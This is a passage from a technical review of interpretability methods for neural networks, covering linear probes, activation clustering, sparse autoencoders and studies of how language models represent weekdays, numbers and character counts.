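| 19 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 29 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Both probes classify every temperature correctly. The second probe's steepness comes from its weight and is not evidence of a sharp border. When a threshold separates the training data perfectly, further training keeps increasing the weight because this always reduces the loss a little more. A new probe would have been just as accurate if the label had changed at 12 degrees or at 30.

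A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. The Othello transformer that Rofin and colleagues studied carried information about squares that didn't affect the next legal moves. And a powerful enough probe may learn the category on its own instead of finding it in the activations.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect when a probe memorises answers instead of reading them from the activations. In a typical control task, every word type gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and researchers train the same kind of probe to predict it. The activations can't contain these labels, so the probe can only memorise which label goes with each word. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the random labels, its high score on parts of speech is little evidence that the activations represent them. The activations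 probably make parts of speech easy to read if the scores are 95% and 60% instead.

A control task does not test for discreteness, though. If we give the 20 temperatures random labels, no single threshold is likely to fit them, so the temperature probe would easily pass. The probe's original labels can be read from the activation, even though the activation is continuous.

Interventions can test whether the network uses the information. One method removes a direction v of length 1 from the activation:

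h′ = h − (h · v)v

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the output changes, the network was using something along v. If it doesn't, the network may not use the information or may have another copy of it. Testing for discreteness still requires partial steering. In Sarfati and colleagues' study, partial steering gave intermediate outputs even though a probe could separate the averages.

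### Grouping activations into latent concepts

Clustering needs no labels, so unlike probing, it can find categories that nobody has thought of in advance. Researchers collect the activations for many tokens in context, group the activations that are close together, treat each group as a latent concept, and interpret it by looking at its tokens.

K-means clusters activations by placing K centres, assigning each activation to the nearest centre, moving each centre to the average of its group, and repeating the last two steps. Hierarchical clustering starts with each activation in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It requires the distance between every pair of activations, or about 20 billion distances for 200,000 tokens.

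Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, fit a codebook to an already trained language model. A small encoder maps each activation into a new space, the method replaces the result with the nearest of its learned codes, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original activation from that code. Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and codes but leaves the language model unchanged. The method then averages all encoded activations that share a code to produce a concept vector. With 500,000 tokens, its memory use peaked at 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 17.5 for K-means. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes for only 200,000 tokens.

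On news articles, one code gathered baseball players such as Jeter and Ramirez, and another gathered football clubs such as Arsenal and Chelsea. To check whether the concepts matter to the model, the team removed the assigned concept's direction from the activation that determines the answer and measured the change in the model's confidence. These are the results for detecting toxic comments:

| Method | RoBERTa | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
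|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 0.466 | 0.123 | 0.168 |
| K-means | 0.483 | 0.050 | 0.157 |
| Hierarchical | 0.481 | 0.080 | 0.167 |

Across three datasets, the codebook had the largest effect in five of six tests on Llama and Qwen, and in one of three on RoBERTa. So the groups capture information that affects the answer. But all the activations came from the last layer, and RoBERTa had already been trained on each task's labels, so some of the grouping may reflect those labels. Codebook size also affects how fine the concepts are, and Yu and colleagues say it needs careful tuning.

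### Groups in a cloud without gaps

K-means returns K groups whether or not the data have any. Suppose activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| K | Boundaries | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.67 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 96% |

When data spread evenly along a line are split into K equal groups, the group centres explain 1 − 1/K² of the variance. Five groups explain 96% even though the data have no gaps, so a high share of explained variance doesn't show that the data form separate clusters. A codebook has the same problem because it also assigns each point to the nearest centre.

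A trained encoder can create gaps between groups of activations that the original activations lack, because its loss usually pulls the encoded activations toward their codes. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) fitted eight codes to the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting its own activations for hidden parts of a video. Liu kept the video model frozen and argues that any structure in the codes must therefore come from it. But Liu also trained a layer between the model and the codes, and within 200 steps the average squared distance to the nearest code fell by a factor of more than 80. Tight groups in that layer's output are therefore weak evidence about the video model itself.

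Liu compared 48 videos of five activities by dividing each into 1,568 patches and finding the most common code. The same code dominated all five activities. It accounted for almost all of archery and high jump, while a second code made up about 10% of bowling and kite flying, and two other codes made up about 30% of marching. Liu concludes that the model represents these activities as graded variations on a common core, with no categorical boundaries between them.

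The evidence for the differences is weak. There were only nine or ten videos per activity, so 10% is about one video. Liu acknowledges that the very small p-values were calculated as if patches from the same video were independent. The shares above imply that the code provides about 0.05 bits about whether a video shows archery or bowling, and 0.17 bits about whether it shows marching or archery. A perfect code would provide 1 bit. (Liu gives 0.036 and 0.117 bits, which match these shares only if calculated with natural logarithms.) The conclusion about gradedness also doesn't follow, because one coarse code could cover several tight clusters.

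Liu suggests a much better test, which is to estimate the density of the activations before quantising them. When points spread evenly from 0 to 1 are assigned to two centres at 0.25 and 0.75, 20% of them lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If there were two real clusters, that range would be almost empty. In thousands of dimensions, most points are far apart even without clusters, so researchers need to repeat the measurement on synthetic activations with the same averages and covariances as the real ones, like those of Finlayson and colleagues.

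Repeating the clustering with different values of K and with new inputs also helps. Going from four groups to five moves every boundary in the even spread, but the border between cats near −1 and dogs near 1 stays in the gap. Liu also proposes shuffling the labels, which instead tests whether the groups match the categories better than chance. Temperatures would pass easily, since groups of high temperatures contain mostly "warm" inputs.

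### Does a concept keep its place?

All three methods work best if a concept's representation stays the same across contexts. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how much it changes in 23 language models. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others that drew attention to features such as the word's category, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is its activation in one of the five prompts minus its activation in the neutral one.

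The displacements had much in common, but they varied from word to word, so context did not simply add the same vector to each. A typical word moved at roughly 38 to 50 degrees to the average direction, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees apart. After allowing for the average shift, no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones.

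The pattern of movement was partly the same across models. Suppose that in model A, the displacement of "cat" has a similarity of 0.9 to the displacement of "dog" and 0.1 to that of "hammer". Hu and colleagues would then predict the displacement of "cat" in model B as 0.9 times B's displacement for "dog" plus 0.1 times B's displacement for "hammer". They used hundreds of words instead of two, and their predictions were significantly better than chance. Relations between concepts were also similar across models within the same prompt. So on the test of identity, a concept's relations to other concepts are more stable than its position.

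A probe's output can also change when representations move. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked directions that separate, for example, factual statements from false ones. Over a simulated conversation, statements that began on the factual side could end up on the false side, and vice versa. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts mostly stayed where they were. A probe that works on isolated statements may therefore give the opposite answer a few turns into a conversation, even though its direction still separates other facts correctly.

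## Sparse autoencoders and the search for basic units

An activation can represent several things at once. For example, the activation for "Monday" in an email about a deadline can represent a weekday, a capitalised word and part of a warning. A clustering algorithm puts each activation in a single group, while a sparse autoencoder describes it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. Each direction belongs to one latent, and many researchers hoped that the latents would be the network's own basic units.

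### More features than dimensions

The method builds on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, with a separate direction for each feature. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated features.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

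Rarity matters because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Suppose three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When all three are present, they sum to (0, 0), which is also the activation when none is present. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, then when one is present, at least one of the others is too only about 2% of the time. If each is present half the time, that rises to 75%.

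In later toy models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that almost every feature's vector had a length close to either 1, meaning the network stored the feature fully, or 0, meaning it left the feature out. Frequent features tended to be better represented.

### How the autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values f, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

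f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The standard loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latent values)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, keeps most latents at zero. Training changes the autoencoder but not the network.

For the three features in a plane, a good autoencoder uses their directions as both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, with b_enc and b_dec at zero:

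| Features present | Activation x | Latent values | Reconstruction x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

The autoencoder recovers single features perfectly, halves the strength of a pair, and misses all three when they occur together.

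The sparsity penalty leads training to these directions, which reconstruction alone would not do. If we turn all three latents by 60 degrees, each feature lies midway between two of them, and the autoencoder can still rebuild it exactly by setting both to 1. But the latent values now add up to 2 instead of 1, so with λ = 0.1 the loss for a single feature is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the correct directions (ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes). Many newer designs, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent values.

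### Is the list complete?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions that latents would have to meet to be the network's own units. The list of latents would have to be complete, each latent would have to be indivisible, and the list would have to be unique, so every training run would have to recover the same one.

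"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether smaller autoencoders miss features that larger ones find. It uses eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and adds latents from larger autoencoders to smaller ones, a method called stitching. If the smaller autoencoder already represents "blue" correctly, a second "blue" latent doubles its strength and makes the reconstruction worse. If the new latent represents something the smaller autoencoder lacks, the reconstruction improves.

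In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, meaning that their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to improve it. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3.

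The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the largest showed no sign of being complete either. The average squared error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest. However, some of that improvement comes from splitting old latents into finer ones, so we can't infer from the remaining error how many concepts are still missing.

### Latents that split, merge and absorb each other

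As a dictionary grows, one broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. This isn't necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and either level of detail may be useful.

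Larger dictionaries also merge features that the network may represent separately. Suppose that "blue" has the direction (1, 0) and "square" has the direction (0, 1), so a blue square gives (1, 1). Two separate latents need a total value of 2 to rebuild it. A single "blue square" latent pointing along (0.71, 0.71) needs only 1.41, so its penalty is lower. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may end up with nine combinations instead of six basic features.

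Leask and colleagues looked for latents that combine simpler concepts by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the first's 49,152 directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

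The latents can therefore be divided, though the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The second autoencoder is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so its latents may be combinations too. A concept can still be stable if it is divisible. A network could represent Einstein the same way every time even if that representation is partly a sum of "scientist" and "German".

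Absorption is more misleading than splitting, because it makes a latent fail to activate on some members of the category it seems to represent. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent in Gemma-2-2B that is active for most tokens starting with S but not for "short", which activates a separate latent. This second latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal. Disabling the second latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Disabling it had no significant effect once the team had removed its "starts with S" component.

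This happens for the same reason as with the blue square, because combining features lets the autoencoder use fewer active latents. "Short" always starts with S, so one latent can represent both the word and its first letter. To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues built activations from four known features at right angles to one another and gave the autoencoder one latent for each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent stayed inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of both features.

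Categories that nest inside each other, such as canaries and animals, have this structure. An "animal" latent that is silent for canaries would make the network's concept of an animal seem to exclude them, even if the gap were only in the dictionary. In the letter experiments, a linear probe could still read the first letter of "short" from the network's activation. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, with more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

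### A different seed, a different dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the same latents recur across training runs. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. An algorithm then matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize their total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

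For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. An autoencoder with about 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the other eight runs. Some of these seed-dependent latents still had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

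More data helps up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one Gemma-2-2B setup, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million. They also prove that the dictionaries converge as the data grow, but only if all the best solutions contain the same directions, because more data cannot rule out either of two dictionaries with the same loss.

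Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that much of the disagreement between runs matters less than these figures suggest. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The average likelihood of reappearing was about 75%. This isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the model, layer and dictionary size differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

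The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

The unstable latents also occupied nearly the same part of activation space in each run. The main directions of one run's unstable latents described those of other runs almost as well as their own main directions did. An experiment with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane, showed how this can happen. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the autoencoder found the plane but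 divided it up differently in each run.

This explanation is plausible for GPT-2, but the evidence is weaker there than in the artificial case. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 59 to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, which is still far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent has this cause.

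The type of autoencoder made a large difference, even though the network and layer were the same:

| Type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The instability varies too much between types of sparse autoencoder to come only from the network. The ReLU version was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. A stable dictionary can still be wrong. Absorption lowers the loss whenever features are nested, so the same misleading latent could easily appear in every run.

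### When a concept varies continuously

The plane of three features also shows how a smooth concept can produce unstable latents. Suppose the activations are instead spread evenly around a circle, as they might be for hue, and an autoencoder has three latents 120 degrees apart. Turning the whole autoencoder by 60 degrees leaves its loss unchanged, because the circle looks the same from every angle. With three separate features, the penalty was lower in one position than in the other, but here the two are equal, so the random seed determines the position. Each latent's nearest counterpart in the turned version has a cosine of only 0.5, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7. The two runs would therefore share no latents, even though they describe the same circle.

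Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this accounts for some of the seed dependence in real models. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface in activation space, and they distinguish three ways for an autoencoder to represent one:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents is active all along the curve, and their values change smoothly with position.
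- Shattering: each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, with hardly any overlap.
- Dilution: many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group is enough to describe the whole curve.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week, five types of autoencoder needed far more latents to rebuild a curve than the number of dimensions it occupied. This puts them in the dilution category. When the concept was years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

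Latents are poor evidence of boundaries between concepts, because an autoencoder, like K-means, can divide a continuous curve into stretches whether or not the network treats them as separate. Bhalla and colleagues found latents that responded selectively to particular days of the week, but different types of autoencoder divided the space around the weekday activations in different ways.

The information about the curve is still there, but spread over a group of latents. To find such groups, the team measured which latents are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. Either pattern can indicate a shared curve, since latents that cover different parts of it are rarely active at once. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and revealed a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements.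 It is less reliable when latents respond to several unrelated concepts.

### Does an unstable tool mean an unstable network?

Networks could still have stable units despite this evidence. We can see why by looking at cases where the units are known in advance.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a fixed direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK recovered only 3, yet still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the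 most frequent.

This problem may be harder than the one real networks pose, because so many features are active in so few dimensions. But TopK's near-perfect result in the first setting shows that the activations there contained enough information to find the features. Those features were fixed and separate by design, so the other types of autoencoder failed because of how they work. The absorption Chanin and colleagues found has the same kind of cause, since the absorbed feature existed all along.

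*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast in networks trained to solve physics equations. When autoencoders were trained from different random seeds, their matched latents had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable even when the networks themselves were retrained.

Interpretable latents don't prove the opposite conclusion either. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how easy their latents were to interpret (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on how well single latents identified known concepts (0.69 compared with 0.72). In one of these versions, training could still change the directions a good deal, so the comparison is weaker evidence. Each direction could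 move until its cosine with its random starting point fell to 0.8, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point.

Gerasimov and colleagues' control with an untrained network is more informative. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, it was still possible to describe the latents convincingly, but few of them recurred across seeds. The recurring latents in the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something the network learned. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's work on error correction gives some support to this conclusion, since Gemma-2-9B's response to autoencoder directions was slightly closer to its response to concept directions than to its response to random ones.

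Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether networks have a single list of basic units, and none of this evidence proves that they do. But a changing dictionary can't show whether such a list exists, because both fixed features and smooth curves can produce a dictionary that changes. Researchers still need to test intermediate activations directly to tell the two apart.

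## Weekdays, numbers and counts: separate states or a continuous curve

Researchers have tested intermediate activations most directly on the days of the week. Some experiments suggest that language models represent the week as a continuous ring, while newer ones suggest seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

### The week as a ring

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the ring with sparse autoencoders. They grouped latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the seven days in calendar order.

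The circle counts as a single two-dimensional feature because no rotation of the axes splits it into two simpler ones. A split would require the two coordinates to be statistically independent, or never both non-zero. On a circle of radius 1, a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent, and most points have two non-zero coordinates. Seven evenly spaced points meet this definition as well as a full ring does, so the definition doesn't settle whether the feature is continuous.

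The ring also takes part in computation. The team gave the models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The team then moved the activation for the day in the prompt to the ring position of another day k,

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

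In ordinary prompts, the activations sat at seven corners, with none between them. But when Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations shifted toward Sunday and Tuesday respectively, which suggested that the angle might represent time continuously.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered along the ring in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between one day and another, either along the curve or along a straight line. Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but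 jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line.

The team fitted a second curve through the average output probabilities for the seven answers. Steering along the ring kept the outputs much closer to this curve than steering in a straight line did (an average distance of 0.34 versus 0.93). They also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the second curve, and found paths that bent much like the ring.

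These results show that steering works better when it follows the order of the days. They provide less evidence about the space between days, because each curve is interpolated between only seven averages. An output split evenly between Monday and Tuesday lies near the second curve even if no real question leads the model to produce it.

### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues went looking for something in between. Besides steering around the ring, they computed how strongly layer 28 responds to a tiny change at layer 2, both on the ring and at other distances from its centre. The response was weakest at the seven days. These regions of low sensitivity extended inward and outward from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between days than at them:

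| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Toward or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The contrast is large for movement from one day toward another, and slight or absent for other changes. It also can't answer the question alone because, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that real inputs produce. A search for inputs that might fill the gaps provides stronger evidence.

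If the ring represented time continuously through the week, the time of day would shift a day's position along it. Each day would cover about 51 degrees (360/7), and late evening would lie almost 26 degrees past the middle of its day. In sentences that combined 22 clock hours with the seven days, the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shifts went in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

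Llama represents the hour mostly along a separate direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekday ring. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by steering prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway toward a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). Moving it the same distance along the part of the difference between "early" and "late" that lies outside that plane made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the direction.

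The gaps might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. In the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained, the activation for an even belief between two hidden states lay halfway between the activations for each state. If weekdays worked this way, the activation for an even split between Monday and Wednesday would point at Tuesday, at about 62% of the ring's radius. But in sentences such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", most activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two days and moved inward. Their radius was 21 to 27% smaller than when the sentence specified one day. For neighbouring days, which matter most for the gaps, the two spokes were too close for the activations to separate cleanly.

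Finally, the team collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. Measured in units of the ring's radius, activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the gaps between days seemed full. To remove the effect of the surrounding text, the team ran each excerpt with each of the seven days as its last word and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the days formed seven distinct clusters.

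This subtraction would not hide movement around the ring. If some text turned all seven days by 20 degrees, their average would stay at the centre and the turn would still be visible. The surrounding text mostly shifted the whole ring rather than turning it.

### Why layers 2 and 28 disagree

Steering at layer 2 gives steps and steering at layer 28 gives a smooth change, partly because of how much processing remains. The toy network from the discussion of stable regions, in which each layer adds ½(x − x³), shows the effect:

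| Steered activation | After one more layer | After four more layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one layer left, equal steps in the activation produce fairly even steps in the output, but with four layers left, most of the change happens near zero. A smooth response close to the output therefore doesn't rule out separate states in earlier layers.

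The two experiments also steered different representations. When a model is asked what day comes two days after Monday, it represents Monday at the word "Monday" and the answer, Wednesday, at the last position before its reply. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answer. When Gupta and colleagues reran these prompts, they could not read the answer at that position at layer 2, and their accuracy did not pass 80% until layer 18. Steering the word "Monday" at layer 2 produced a stepwise change, while steering the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth one. These results don't conflict, because a nearly finished answer can blend the probabilities of two days without the model having any concept of a day between them.

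The choice of layer also complicates the case for separate states. The experiments on uncertainty and web text used activations from layer 28, whereas the sensitivity map shows the effects of changes made at layer 2. Natural activations therefore cluster at a layer where steering has smooth effects. Only the test of the predicted hour covered every layer from 2 to 28.

Gupta and colleagues also give three reasons for caution. The names of the days partly explain the steps in the output, although the seven-peaked pattern also appears with random sets of other words. The fitted curve may be a poor guess at where intermediate activations would lie, which could itself explain the high sensitivity there. Weekdays are already seven distinct items, which makes them a favourable case for finding separate states.

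### A jump at ten

Numbers increase in small steps, but their written form changes abruptly at 10 and 100, where it gains a digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether activations also change abruptly at those points in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Cacioli registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

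For the boundary at 10, Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed", averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair. He compared these distances with two predictions:

continuous: |log x − log y|

with a boundary: |log x − log y| + 1 if exactly one of the numbers is below 10

Both predictions put 8 and 9 about 0.12 apart. For 9 and 10, the continuous prediction is 0.11 and the other is 1.11, because it adds 1 when a pair crosses the boundary. The comparison uses only the order of the distances, and adding 1 is enough to rank every pair that crosses the boundary above every pair that doesn't. The prediction with the added 1 is crude, but it fitted better than the continuous one at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models.

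The table shows how much the rank correlation changes when the prediction includes a boundary. In the last row, the models first read a list of made-up words such as "blicket" in a fixed order, and the boundary falls at an arbitrary place in that order.

| Where the boundary is | Change in correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.023 to 0.087 |
| 15 (control) | Negative in all six models |
| 100 | 0.162 to 0.476 |
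| 150 (control) | 0.012 to 0.042 |
| Between cold and hot, about 22 °C | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Ordered made-up words | 0.004 to 0.017 |

The effect is clear at 100 but smaller at 10. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gain of 0.023 at 10 is hardly larger than the gain of 0.017 at 150, where no digit is added. Cacioli acknowledges that 150 is not a clean control. A simpler measure better supports a jump at 10. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times the average distance between other neighbours, while the same ratio at 15 was close to 1.

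The numbers on each side of the boundary remain graded. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the continuous prediction alone had a correlation of 0.92 with the real distances. Activations can therefore jump at the boundary and still follow a continuous scale.

### A boundary without a known category

Cacioli also asked the models whether numbers had one digit or two. Gemma switched its answer at exactly 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12, but Llama, Mistral and Phi showed no usable boundary. Since all the models had the jump in their activations, he concludes that the format of the input can create a boundary even when a model can't apply the category. The temperature results seem to support him, because no boundary appeared between "hot" and "cold", which are familiar categories but don't differ in the written form of the numbers.

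Both parts of this argument have weaknesses. Failing a multiple-choice question is poor evidence that a model lacks a category, because Mistral strongly favoured one answer position whatever the question, and Phi was at chance even when asked which of two numbers was larger. The border between hot and cold is also vague, as Cacioli notes. The temperatures ran from −20 to 100 °C, and the minus signs and changes in the number of digits could have obscured a boundary at 22 °C.

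Llama's vocabulary has a single token for 9 and another for 10, so the model receives two arbitrary token numbers instead of the digits. If it represents the two differently because of their digit count, it must have learned this difference in format from how the training text uses the tokens, without being taught the category.

It's also unclear how much the jump affects what the models do. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli pushed activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, and measured the change in the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger. At layer 5 the change was 0.62, but at layer 16, where the boundary was more pronounced, it was only 0.02. Part of this drop may come from the method, which scaled the push by the size of a probe's weights. If activations are twice as large in a later layer, the probe needs weights half as large,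 so the push is a quarter as large relative to the activations.

### Counting characters along a curve

Character counts give the clearest evidence for a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out the lengths.

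The team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who relied on the probe might have concluded that the model represented the count along a straight line.

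A variant of the sparse autoencoder divided this curve among ten latents. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths gave the position between them, so they were not ten separate categories of line length, although they might look that way if taken alone. Activations rebuilt from the ten latents followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. The curve and the latents describe the same representation, and the division into ten comes from the autoencoder's dictionary.

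Interventions showed that the model uses this representation. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six dimensions hurt line-break predictions much more than predictions of other tokens.

The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by their inner product. As a simplified example, place a count of i characters at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and a width of k at 2k degrees. If an attention head first turns the count by 10 degrees, the inner product is

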